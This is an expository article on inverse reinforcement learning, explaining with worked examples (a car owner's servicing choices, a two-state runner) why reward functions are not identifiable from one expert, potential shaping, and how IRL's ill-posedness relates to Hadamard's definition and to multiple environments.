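# Identifiability and Ill-Posedness in Inferring Reward Functions: When Several Expert Environments Give a Unique Answer

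## What does it mean to infer a reward function from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives the agent a number for each thing it does, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In IRL, an observer has a record of behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of a labour economist watching workers choose between job offers and an engineer recording expert helicopter pilots.

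Many different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Nearly all work on this problem shares a model of decision-making, and we need that model to see why this happens and what might be done about it.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes someone who makes one choice after another in a world that responds partly by chance. Take a car owner who decides each month whether to drive on or to have the car serviced. The condition of the car, sound or worn, is the state. Driving on and servicing are the actions. The transition probability T(s′|s,a) is the chance that the car will be in state s′ next month if it is in state s now and the owner takes action a. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the car came to be in that state. The reward r(s,a) is a number for how good the month itself is for the owner. Suppose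 the numbers are these:

| Car this month | Action | Reward | Car next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Drive on | 5 | Sound with probability 0.75, worn with 0.25 |
| Sound | Service | −1 | Sound |
| Worn | Drive on | 2 | Worn |
| Worn | Service | −1 | Sound |

The owner also cares less about later months than about this one. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to just under 1, is the weight on reward one step later. With γ = 0.8, next month's reward counts for 0.8 of its size, and the reward of the month after that for 0.64. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor together make up the environment. For convenience, the environment includes everything except the reward function, even though the discount factor arguably belongs to the owner.

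A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the owner takes action a in state s. The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward that the owner can expect from state s onward. Suppose the owner always drives a sound car on and always services a worn one. Then a sound car has value 20 and a worn one 15, and the two numbers support each other:

20 = 5 + 0.8 × (0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 15)

15 = −1 + 0.8 × 20

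Driving the worn car for one more month and only then returning to the rule would bring 2 + 0.8 × 15 = 14. So the service is the better choice, by 1, even though the month of the service is itself worse by 3. Calculations of this kind come up so often that the result has its own symbol. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and acting well ever after:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

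The sum runs over all the states that might come next.

### Two kinds of expert

In IRL, "expert" means the observed agent, which is assumed to act well by its own reward but need not be good at anything else.

A strictly optimal expert always takes an action with the highest Q, so its behaviour reveals very little about the reward. The car owner would always service a worn car whether a month of driving it paid 2, 2.9 or −50. At 3 the two actions tie, and above 3 the owner never services a worn car. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, such an agent's choices do not vary smoothly with the reward, but stay the same and then change abruptly.

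For this reason, most of the theory assumes an entropy-regularised expert, who gets a bonus for keeping choices random. The bonus in each state is λ times the entropy of the policy there, −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when one action is certain and greatest when all actions are equally likely. The temperature λ sets how much randomness is worth relative to reward. For this expert, V(s) includes the expected bonuses as well as the rewards.

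The best policy then follows from a short argument. One can read the bonus as a payment of −λ log π(a|s) each time the expert takes action a, so that rare actions earn more. If one action were still better than another after this payment, the expert would gain by taking it more often, which would shrink its payment. At the optimum all actions must therefore come out equal, and their common worth is the value of the state:

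Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) = V(s), for every action a

Solving for the policy gives the formula on which most of the later results rest:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

The probabilities in a state have to add up to one, and this fixes V:

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

This is the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation has the largest Q in place of the logarithm. Since Q includes the values of later states, V appears on both sides, and we have to solve for all states at once. Kang proves that there is exactly one solution for a given reward. Each reward function therefore leads to a single policy, and it makes sense to ask whether we can recover the reward function from that policy.

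With λ = 1, the car owner's values are about 20.35 for a sound car and 15.67 for a worn one. The owner now services a worn car only 68 per cent of the time and otherwise drives on. With a sound car, where much more is at stake, the owner drives on more than 99 per cent of the time. Raising λ moves all these choices towards even odds, while lowering it towards zero makes the owner behave like the strict expert again.

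Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone really values randomness for its own sake, and economists have long explained the same formula differently. In their account, people always take the best action, but each action also carries a temporary private payoff that the observer cannot see (the owner has a busy week, say, or a free afternoon near the garage). If these hidden payoffs follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the observer sees exactly the probabilities above. Kang shows that the two models produce identical data once set to the same scale, so no observer could distinguish them from choices alone. For inferring rewards, it therefore doesn't matter which model is correct, as long as one of them is.

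### The inverse problem

The question is older than machine learning. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked how to find every performance index (the score a designer wants to optimise) for which a given rule for controlling a system is optimal. Kalman solved the case of a linear system with a single control variable and quadratic losses. In the 1970s, economists tried to recover people's utility functions from their decisions. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for learning agents and, according to Cao and colleagues, already recognised that it is ill-posed, a mathematical term that covers more than the lack of a unique answer.

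Two years later, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing among them. The key issue for Ng and Russell was what they called degeneracy, the large number of rewards that fit. As a heuristic, they preferred a reward that distinguishes the observed policy as much as possible from other policies. This produces one answer, but it is not guaranteed to be the expert's own reward.

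Two of their three algorithms assume that the observer knows the whole policy, and the third works from a limited set of recorded trajectories. Cao and colleagues separate the problem of learning the policy from that of inferring the reward. If an observer watches an entropy-regularised expert for long enough, in an environment where every state can lead eventually to every other, they will see every action taken in every state many times. They can then estimate the policy and the transition probabilities by counting. The share of worn-car months in which the owner chose a service approaches π(service|worn), and the share of worn cars still worn after another month's driving approaches the corresponding transition probability. (A strict owner never drives a worn car, so a record of that owner's months would not show what happens when one is driven.) In the limit, the observer knows the policy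 and the transition probabilities exactly. Cao and colleagues take the discount factor and the temperature as known too, so the idealised inverse problem is to find the reward, the only remaining unknown.

Nobody is ever in this position, but the idealisation separates a lack of data from a lack of information. If the observer has seen only ten months of driving, more months will help. But if two reward functions lead to the same policy, they also lead to the same distribution of data, and no method can tell them apart, however long the record. Kang describes this kind of failure as "a fact about the model" rather than a quirk of any estimator. Any ambiguity in the idealised problem will therefore remain in every practical version, at least until someone adds an assumption or a new kind of observation.

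The owner services a worn car 68 per cent of the time and drives it on the other 32 per cent, so the policy formula gives a gap in Q of λ log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75, in favour of the service. The service lowers this month's reward by 3 and raises discounted later value by 3.75, but the observer can recover only the sum of these two effects. Cao and colleagues see separating immediate reward from the expert's interest in future states as the basic difficulty of IRL. Even a perfect record of one expert in one environment leaves infinitely many rewards possible.

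### Why not just copy the behaviour?

If the aim is to do what the expert does, the reward function matters little, because one can estimate the expert's policy and use it. This is called imitation learning. The reward becomes important when the environment changes.

Suppose the garage gets worse, and a service now restores a worn car only one time in four. The strict owner, with the same rewards as before, stops going because continuing to drive a worn car is now worth 10, while a visit to the garage followed by the best later choices is worth only 8.5. Someone who knew the rewards could have predicted this change in advance, but someone who had copied the old rule would keep taking worn cars to the garage and, starting from a worn car, would get a value of 5 instead of 10.

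Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules depend on their circumstances, so a new government policy will change those rules. Statistical patterns from before the change are therefore a poor guide to behaviour after it. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that past data hardly show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated what Danish car buyers want and used those estimates to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

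A reward can fit the observed behaviour and still give wrong predictions in cases like these. For example, an observer who watched the strict owner while the garage was still good might infer a reward of −5 for driving a worn car, when the true reward is 2. That guess fits the old behaviour perfectly but wrongly implies that the owner will keep using the garage once it is bad. Rawat and Rust raise the same concern about self-driving cars. A system that has learned a reward from city traffic, without properly separating what drivers want from how traffic moves, may do well in the city and badly on country roads.

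The other main reason for wanting the reward is to give a machine a person's aims. Writing down a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg is hard, and demonstrating the task is often easier. A machine that has recovered the reward can practise in simulation, including in situations the demonstrations never covered. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent. An ambiguous reward may be good enough for imitating people on familiar roads, but it becomes a worry if the machine is to pursue the same aim somewhere new.

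### The constant that never matters

Adding the same number to every reward never changes the expert's behaviour, so this ambiguity is always present but harmless. If we add 10 to every reward in the car owner's table, each month brings 10 more whatever the owner does. With γ = 0.8, the extra is worth 10 + 8 + 6.4 + … = 50. For the strict owner in the original environment, the value of servicing a worn car rises from 15 to 65 and the value of driving it on rises from 14 to 64, so servicing is still better by 1. In general, adding c to every reward raises every V and every Q by c/(1 − γ). The entropy-regularised policy depends only on Q(s,a) − V(s), so it does not change either.

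This relies on the problem continuing forever. If the owner could sell the car and receive no reward afterwards, an extra 10 a month would be a reason to keep it, and the constant would affect behaviour. The continuing problems that Cao and colleagues study have no such exit. The argument also does not depend on the particular transition probabilities or discount factor, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the constant as something that cannot be determined, however many experts are observed. Predicting behaviour does not require knowing the constant, since it has no effect in a new continuing environment either.

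Doubling every reward doesn't change how a strict expert behaves, but it makes an entropy-regularised expert favour higher-value actions more strongly, because the rewards have grown relative to λ. So when λ is known, the scale of the rewards is not arbitrary, although adding a constant to all of them still leaves behaviour unchanged.

When researchers in this field say that a reward function is unique, they mean that it is identifiable up to a constant. All the reward functions that fit perfect data differ only by one number added to every value. Such data therefore determine every difference between values, such as the 3 by which a month in a sound car beats a month in a worn one. An observer who inferred 105, 102 and 99 instead of the owner's 5, 2 and −1 would have solved the problem, because every value is higher by the same 100.

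## Why can one expert in one environment not reveal the reward?

A strict expert's choices only place loose limits on the reward. An entropy-regularised expert's choice probabilities give exact equations, but there are always fewer equations than unknown rewards.

### What a strict expert's choices rule out

If an agent receives the same reward whatever it does, every policy is optimal, including the one the observer recorded. A constant reward therefore fits any strict expert in any environment. Amin and Singh (2016) conclude in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a method that always recognised indifference would sometimes misread an agent that isn't indifferent, because an indifferent agent may happen to behave exactly like one that has aims. Their definition of success therefore requires a method to find the right answer only when the true reward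 is not constant.

Other reward functions fit the behavior and are just as uninformative. One gives the agent 1 each time it takes the action that the observer saw, and 0 for anything else. Cao and colleagues mention a version in which the reward for the observed action can be any positive number, though it is safest to keep it equal across states. If staying in one state earned 1 and staying in another earned 10, an agent in the first state might do better to give up a reward and move.

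In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the whole set of fits takes the form of a list of inequalities. In the version that Amin and Singh restate, the reward depends only on the state, so it forms a list R with one entry per state. A policy π is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a

Here P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes action a in every state, P_π is the same matrix when it follows the policy, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the state values under the policy. Multiplying it by P_π − P_a gives, for each state, the expected value of the next state under the policy minus its expected value under action a. The reward in the current state is the same for either choice, so this difference determines which is better. The policy is optimal if no single change of action, in any state, raises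 the expected value of the next state.

The same reasoning works when rewards also depend on actions. For the strict car owner, who always drives a sound car and always services a worn one, it comes down to two inequalities:

r(sound, service) ≤ [5 × r(sound, drive) + r(worn, service)] / 6

r(worn, drive) ≤ [2 × r(sound, drive) + r(worn, service)] / 3

The right side of each inequality is an average of the two rewards the owner collects, with weights that depend on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. The left side is the reward for something the owner never does. With the true rewards, the inequalities become −1 ≤ 4 and 2 ≤ 3, and the owner would stop servicing worn cars if the 2 rose above 3. We can learn only these two upper limits from the owner's behaviour, but four rewards are unknown.

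Conditions like these are linear in the rewards, so if two reward functions fit, any mixture of them also fits, as does any positive multiple of either. If the observer also sets a highest and a lowest possible reward, the reward functions that fit form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. The true reward is in this polytope, but the expert's behaviour doesn't show where, so any rule for picking one point has to rely on something other than the behaviour.

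### Exact equations, but too few of them

An entropy-regularised expert gives away much more, because its choice probabilities reveal the gaps in Q. Writing out Q in the condition Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) = V(s) and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The observer knows everything on the right except V. If the behaviour also revealed V, the reward would follow at once.

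Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues rules this out. Any function v that assigns a number to each state can replace V in the formula. The formula then gives the only reward function for which the observed policy is optimal and the expert's values are exactly v, so the policy fits a different reward function for every choice of v.

Half of the proof is the rearrangement above, since a reward that fits has to satisfy the formula with its own values in it. For the other half, choose v freely, define r by the formula, and check that the expert's values really do come out as v. With this r, the reward plus the discounted later value is λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The soft Bellman equation turns this into

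λ log Σₐ exp((λ log π(a|s) + v(s))/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s)

because the probabilities add up to one. So v solves the soft Bellman equation, and that equation has only one solution. The policy formula then returns the observed π. Cao and colleagues prove the uniqueness directly by looking at the gap between the expert's values and v. Where the gap is smallest, the equation makes it at least γ times itself, which is impossible for a negative number when γ is below 1. By the same argument, the largest gap can't be positive, so there is no gap.

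The table applies the theorem to the car owner with λ = 1. One column sets v to 0 in both states. The last column uses deliberately implausible values, 0 for a sound car and 100 for a worn one.

| Car this month | Action | True reward | Reward if v = 0 everywhere | Reward if v(sound) = 0, v(worn) = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Drive on | 5 | −0.01 | −20.01 |
| Sound | Service | −1 | −5.07 | −5.07 |
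| Worn | Drive on | 2 | −1.13 | 18.87 |
| Worn | Service | −1 | −0.39 | 99.61 |

In all three columns, the owner services a worn car 68 per cent of the time. Under the true reward, the owner gives up 3 units of reward this month by servicing the car, for the sake of later months. With v = 0, the owner prefers servicing for its own sake, by about 0.74. In the last column, the owner gets a very large reward for servicing a worn car, but still drives on 32 per cent of the time because the car then stays worn and the owner can collect that reward next month.

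When v is 0 everywhere, the formula becomes r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). The future is then worth the same from every state, so the agent can act on the immediate reward alone. Cao and colleagues call such an agent myopic. They argue that many methods in the popular maximum entropy IRL family tacitly assume a myopic expert. This assumption doesn't worsen the fit to the expert's behavior, because Theorem 1 allows any v, but it can badly distort what the observer concludes about the expert's aims.

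Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| rewards to find. The policy gives |A| probabilities in each state, but they sum to one, so only |A| − 1 of them are independent. That makes |S|(|A| − 1) observed numbers and leaves |S| numbers free, one for each state. In the car owner's case, there are four rewards, and the policy gives two numbers. More actions wouldn't help, because each one adds one unknown and one observation per state. One of the free numbers is the harmless constant, so |S| − 1 of them matter.

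### Potential shaping

This freedom was already familiar from another problem. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards one can give a learning agent without changing the policy that is best for it. Their answer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of its usual reward. Along any path, the extra payments cancel almost completely:

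[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The total depends only on where the agent starts, so no choice becomes more or less attractive.

Any two rewards that fit the same entropy-regularised expert differ only by potential shaping. If their value functions are v₁ and v₂, subtracting the second reward's formula from the first's leaves a shaping term with Φ = v₁ − v₂. Kang traces the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for the model in which people have hidden payoffs.

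For a strict expert, shaping is only part of the ambiguity. The strict owner acts the same whether the reward for driving a worn car is 2 or −50. Shaping can't produce that change, because keeping the other three rewards fixed forces both potentials to be zero. The entropy-regularised owner would drive worn cars less often if the reward fell from 2 to −50.

The term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state s′, but r(s,a) does not, so r(s,a) can only include the term's average over the possible next states. That average depends on the transition probabilities. A change to r(s,a) that does not affect the expert's behavior in one environment can therefore affect a second expert's behavior in another.

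### Three motives for the same behaviour

In an example with only two states, A and B, it is easy to see how much the fitting rewards can disagree about what an expert wants. In each state, the expert can aim at A or aim at B. It reaches the state it aims at with probability p and ends up in the other one with probability 1 − p, wherever it starts. Being in A pays x, and choosing the action aimed at A pays y:

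| State | Aim at A | Aim at B |
|---|---|---|
| A | x + y | x |
| B | y | 0 |

The temperature λ is 1. A can stand for being fit, B for being unfit, and aiming at A for going on a run. Then x is how much the expert values being fit, and y is how much the expert enjoys running.

To find the policy, compare the two states first. The expert has the same two actions in both, with the same chances of ending up in A or B. The only difference is that everything pays x more in A. So each Q is higher by x in A, and by the soft Bellman equation the values differ by the same amount:

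V(A) − V(B) = x

Now compare the two actions. Aiming at A pays y more straight away. It also changes the chance of being in A at the next step from 1 − p to p, a difference of 2p − 1, which we can call ρ (rho). Being in A instead of B is worth x, discounted by one step. The gap in Q between the two actions is therefore y + γρx. With λ = 1, this gap is also the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of aiming at A divided by the probability of aiming at B:

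log [π(aim A) / π(aim B)] = y + γρx

The answer is the same in both states, so the whole policy comes down to one number.

Let γ = 1/2 and p = 1, so that the expert always gets where it aims, and suppose it aims at A 75 per cent of the time. The odds are three to one. The observer learns that y + x/2 = ln 3, which is about 1.10, and nothing else. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this equation, including these:

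| x | y | r(A, aim A) | r(A, aim B) | r(B, aim A) | r(B, aim B) | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ln 3 | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 | 0 | Wants to be in A and has no feelings about heading there |
| 0 | ln 3 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 | Likes heading for A and doesn't care about being there |
| 4 ln 3 | −ln 3 | 3.30 | 4.39 | −1.10 | 0 | Wants very much to be in A but dislikes heading there |

Suppose the true reward is (2 ln 3, 0), so the expert runs only to be fit. Someone who runs for pleasure would run on exactly the same share of days, and so would someone who hates running but wants to be fit twice as much as the expert does. The three would behave differently if running no longer made them fit, but in this environment it always does.

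These rewards differ by potential shaping, as they must. A potential of 2 ln 3 for A and 0 for B turns the true reward into the reward of the person who runs for pleasure. Shaping removes the 2 ln 3 for being in A and adds ln 3 for each move towards A, which is the same 2 ln 3 given one step earlier and discounted by half. The result also equals the myopic reward up to a constant, because the policy's log-probabilities, ln 0.75 for aiming at A and ln 0.25 for aiming at B, differ by ln 3.

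The fits form a straight line in the (x, y) plane. By Theorem 1, there are two free numbers for two states. One is the position on this line, and the other is the constant, which we fixed in the table by setting r(B, aim B) to zero. A strict expert with the same true reward would always aim at A, so the observer could conclude only that y + x/2 is not negative, which leaves half the plane.

### Perfect data in a simulation

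Cao and colleagues tried the same thing on a larger problem. They drew random rewards and transition probabilities for 10 states and 5 actions, set γ to 0.95 and λ to 1, and computed the expert's exact policy. They treated the 50 rewards and 10 state values as unknown, and used a standard numerical optimiser to adjust all 60 numbers so that the probabilities from the policy formula matched the expert's as closely as possible. They ran it for 2,000 steps from each of six random starting points.

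The recovered policy was almost perfect, with errors of around one ten-thousandth, but the recovered rewards and state values were wrong. The optimiser had the exact policy and transition probabilities, so sampling error can't explain this. There were 50 unknown rewards but only 40 independent observed numbers, so the rewards that fit perfectly form a ten-dimensional set. The optimiser can stop anywhere in that set, because the true rewards fit no better than the others.

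This was a single randomly drawn problem, so it is a poor guide to how far off a recovered reward will usually be. Worryingly, the fitting error, which users of such a method would normally watch, falls to almost zero whether or not the reward is right.

### Continuous states and actions

Theorem 1 covers finitely many states and actions, but the angles and forces of a robot arm vary continuously. Cao and colleagues worked out one continuous case, inspired by Kalman's. The state and the action are each a single real number, the next state is a linear function of both plus random noise, and the reward is quadratic, with six coefficients. The expert's policy is a bell curve whose centre depends linearly on the state, so three numbers describe it: the slope and intercept of that line and the width of the curve. This leaves three degrees of freedom in the reward, only one of which is the harmless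 constant. Even an observer who knows that the reward is quadratic therefore can't recover it from one expert.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a much more general version. States and actions can come from almost any space on which probabilities make sense (a Borel space). The task ends after a fixed number of steps, and the reward may differ from step to step, so each step has its own potentials. In this setting, two rewards lead to the same distribution of behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus changes that affect only situations the expert has zero probability of reaching.

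These unreachable situations hardly matter in a finite problem where the expert eventually visits every state. In a continuous problem, any exact position may have probability zero, in which case even a huge reward at one precise angle wouldn't affect the data. The expert may also be unable to reach whole regions from where the task begins. Changing the reward wouldn't make an entropy-regularised expert explore them, because it already tries every kind of action. The situations it never reaches therefore depend only on the environment and the starting point.

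Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also describe the hidden part of the reward without starting from potentials. If an agent's entire reward were a shaping term, all actions in a given state would be worth the same, whatever policy it followed afterward. They prove that shaping terms are the only rewards with this property. The simplest example is a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal. One expert therefore can never reveal any component of the reward that, on its own, would make all actions in each state equally good.

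Their paper also connects this failure with plain imitation. If the observer starts with a set of candidate policies and turns each one into its myopic reward, λ log π, then finding the best of these rewards is the same optimisation problem as finding the best candidate policy, even when data are limited. The observer has estimated a policy and written it down as a reward, and knows no more about the expert's aims than someone who copied the behaviour.

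## How does an unidentifiable reward differ from an ill-posed problem?

IRL papers often call the problem ill-posed because of the ambiguity described in the last section. The idea goes back to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who in 1902 set out three requirements for a well-posed problem. A solution must exist, there must be only one, and it must change continuously with the data, so that a small enough error in the data causes only a small error in the solution. A problem that fails any of these requirements is ill-posed.

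When a reward is unidentifiable, the second requirement fails even with perfect data. This makes the problem ill-posed, but an ill-posed problem can also have exactly one solution. A standard example is working out how warm each part of a metal bar was an hour ago from its temperatures now. Two different starting patterns never produce exactly the same temperatures later, so perfect measurements would determine the original pattern. But heat spreads and smooths out fine differences until almost nothing of them remains, so a minute error in the measurements can become a huge error in the reconstruction.

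Econometricians face the same difficulty when they try to recover a quantity's distribution from measurements with random errors. Zinde-Walsh (2010), in *Identification and well-posedness in a class of nonparametric problems*, treats identification and well-posedness as separate questions and thinks the second has had too little attention. In one example, two functions are far apart even though the observations they would produce are arbitrarily close.

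### How IRL can fail each requirement

A single entropy-regularised expert always has a reward that fits, because Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues shows that such rewards exist for any policy that gives every action some probability. Strict experts always have one too, since a constant reward fits any number of them. But when several entropy-regularised experts supposedly share one reward, there may be no reward that fits them all. Suppose two people in the same environment choose differently, one aiming at A 75 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Each reward leads to a single policy, so no reward fits both people. In different environments a clash is harder to spot but just as possible, and Cao and colleagues' theorem about two experts explicitly covers the case in which no common reward exists.

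When no reward fits the records of two experts, the experts may want different things, or the records may differ only by chance. Two finite records of the same person might give 75.3 and 74.6 per cent, and no reward fits both figures exactly. With real data, an observer therefore has to choose the reward that fits best.

Assumptions about the reward can also rule out every solution. In the two-state example, any reward made up of x and y alone leads the expert to aim at A equally often in both states. If the observer assumes this form but the expert aims at A more often from B than from A, no reward of that form fits. Rolland and colleagues mention a more basic worry, that no reward function can express certain tasks. Like nearly everyone in the field, they set it aside by assuming that the expert maximises some reward.

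The last section was about the second requirement, uniqueness. Even if we count rewards that differ by a constant as one solution, a single expert leaves other numbers in the reward undetermined. In the two-state example, the only such number is the position on the line y + x/2 = ln 3.

The third failure involves two experts who both live in the environment where p = 1, so they always get where they aim. Both aim at A 75 per cent of the time, so the second expert adds no information and every point on the line still fits. Now suppose that the observer misrecords one in a thousand of the second expert's moves and so believes that this expert's p is 0.999. If that were true, aiming at A would work slightly less well for the second expert, and someone who valued being in A would aim there slightly less often. Because the second expert aims there just as often as the first, the only reward that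 fits is x = 0 and y = ln 3, which describes the person who runs for pleasure, although the true reward is (2 ln 3, 0).

An error of one move in a million would lead to the same wrong answer. However small the error, the set of solutions shrinks from a line to a single point, so the solution does not change continuously with the data. Rolland and colleagues give a similar warning about their test for whether two experts determine the reward. The test depends on the rank of a matrix (the number of independent equations), which is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities.

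*On Local Inference for Functionals of Ill-Posed Inverse Problems* (2026) describes how common such jumps are in another family of problems, where the equations to be solved depend on an unknown distribution. The jumps occur in the generalised inverse, a standard substitute for solving equations that have many solutions or none. When the variables take finitely many values, the generalised inverse jumps only where an arbitrarily small change can alter the rank, and such cases are exceptional. When the variables are continuous, it always jumps, under a mild condition on their joint density. The result isn't about IRL, but comparing actions in a continuous IRL problem also requires undoing an averaging over next states, so I expect the same difficulty there.

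Two experts in identical environments are one of the exceptional finite cases. A finite IRL problem meets Hadamard's third requirement, that the solution depend continuously on the data, if the environments differ, the observer knows them exactly, and the reward is identifiable. The equations are linear in the logarithms of the choice probabilities, and solving them multiplies an error in those logarithms by at most a fixed factor. But that factor can be enormous when the environments are nearly alike. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned, and reserve "ill-posed" for one whose solution can jump after an arbitrarily small change in the data. With only a few thousand observations, the two may be hard to tell apart in practice.

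### What IRL papers mean by "ill-posed"

In IRL, "ill-posed" nearly always means that only the second requirement, uniqueness, fails. Cao and colleagues write in their abstract that "the problem is ill-posed, and the reward function is not identifiable". Rolland and colleagues call the problem "ill-posed since there always exist infinitely many reward functions" that make the observed policy optimal. Rawat and Rust give the same reason in nearly the same words.

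The opposite term, "well posed", is used just as loosely. For tasks that last a fixed number of steps, Cao and colleagues apply it when the data determine the reward up to a constant, assuming some reward fits the data. Hadamard's definition also requires that a solution exist and that sufficiently small errors in the data change it only slightly. Cao and colleagues discuss stability separately, remarking that good conditioning is "often a key requirement in practice".

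The distinction matters because the three failures do not all have the same remedy. The usual treatment for an ill-posed problem is regularisation, which means adding a penalty for large or jagged solutions and relaxing it as the data improve. When the problem has one solution but is unstable, this can work very well, and the answer approaches the true solution. If many solutions fit the data, the answer approaches whichever of them the penalty favours, which may not be the true one. An engineer who knows ill-posed problems from work on heat flow or medical imaging could easily mistake IRL for a problem that is only unstable.

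Amin and Singh noticed that calling IRL ill-posed also affected what researchers tried to do. Some earlier researchers who described it this way had data from several environments, which might have narrowed down the reward, but they aimed only to predict or imitate the agent. Amin and Singh agree that this is a reasonable aim, but object to treating all the ambiguity as permanent. They proposed a way to tell which part of it is permanent.

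### Differences that no experiment could reveal

Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Observing the agent in more of these environments therefore can't distinguish the two rewards. Amin and Singh regard them as two ways of writing the same incentives, and call the failure to choose between them representational unidentifiability.

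For strict experts, adding the same constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by the same positive number gives an equivalent reward function. The inequalities from the last section only require certain weighted sums of rewards to be at least zero, and multiplying every reward by 100 does not change the sign of any sum. As Amin and Singh put it, it makes no difference to the agent whether the rewards are in dollars or cents.

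Amin and Singh remove this freedom by subtracting the lowest reward from every reward and dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent exactly when this normalisation makes them identical. A strict expert can therefore reveal, at most, how the rewards are spaced relative to one another.

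An entropy-regularised expert's behaviour does reveal the scale of the rewards, but only to an observer who knows λ. Doubling both λ and every reward leaves the expert's policy unchanged, so *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets λ to 1 by convention and measures all rewards in those units.

Strict experts can also reveal the reward's scale if the observer can compare it with a known reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person who brings the same private reward to many tasks, each of which adds a known reward of its own. One example is a driver who cares about courtesy and also has to parallel park. If the weight on courtesy doubled, the driver would more often give up a good parking space to avoid boxing in a neighbour. In this setting,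 two private rewards are behaviourally equivalent only if they differ by a constant. The paper calls the remaining ambiguity "merely representational and of no real consequence".

The boundary of the representational part therefore depends on what the observer can vary. I am also not sure that everything Amin and Singh put there belongs there. They include the trivial reward, which is the same everywhere and which no series of experiments on strict experts can rule out. But by their own definition it is not behaviourally equivalent to a reward that favours some policies, because the two have different sets of optimal policies. This difference in incentives stays hidden only because an indifferent agent might follow any policy. The problem doesn't arise with entropy-regularised experts, since an indifferent one would choose all actions equally often, and an expert who aims at A 75 per cent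 of the time clearly doesn't.

### Differences that another environment could reveal

Amin and Singh call the rest of the ambiguity experimental unidentifiability. Here the rewards are not equivalent, but the environments observed so far do not distinguish them.

They illustrate this with an agent in a grid of squares with walls. The agent always takes a shortest route to a square marked x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little less and go through y whenever a shortest route to x allows. Its behaviour in this grid is the same either way. With the walls in other places, the agent's routes show that it values y too. From a third layout, the observer also learns something about the sizes of the two rewards. There, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If it can stay on whichever square it reaches, and the other squares are worth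 nothing, then the reward at y must be at least γ⁷ times the reward at x.

The three motives in the two-state example are another case of this. All three people aim at A 75 per cent of the time when p = 1. If they instead reach the state they aim at only three times in four (p = 3/4), ρ falls from 1 to 1/2, and the log-odds of aiming at A become y + x/4. The person who runs only to be fit, with (2.20, 0), now aims at A 63.4 per cent of the time, while the person who runs for pleasure, with (0, 1.10), still aims at it 75 per cent of the time. One environment in which they behave differently is enough to show that their rewards are not equivalent. Potential shaping is therefore an experimental ambiguity in general, even though no amount of data from the first environment would remove it.

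The definition covers every environment that one can write down, including many that nobody could build. A psychologist can move the walls of a mouse's maze but can't make a step in one corner take the mouse to the opposite corner. An ambiguity may therefore remain because nobody can build the environment that would remove it. Amin and Singh give procedures for choosing environments both with and without limits on which ones are available.

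### Rules that choose one reward

Most earlier work on IRL used a single environment and looked for a rule to choose among the rewards that fit the expert's behavior. Amin and Singh picture the fitting rewards as a region and the chosen reward as a point in it. A second environment rules out part of the region, which may include the chosen point.

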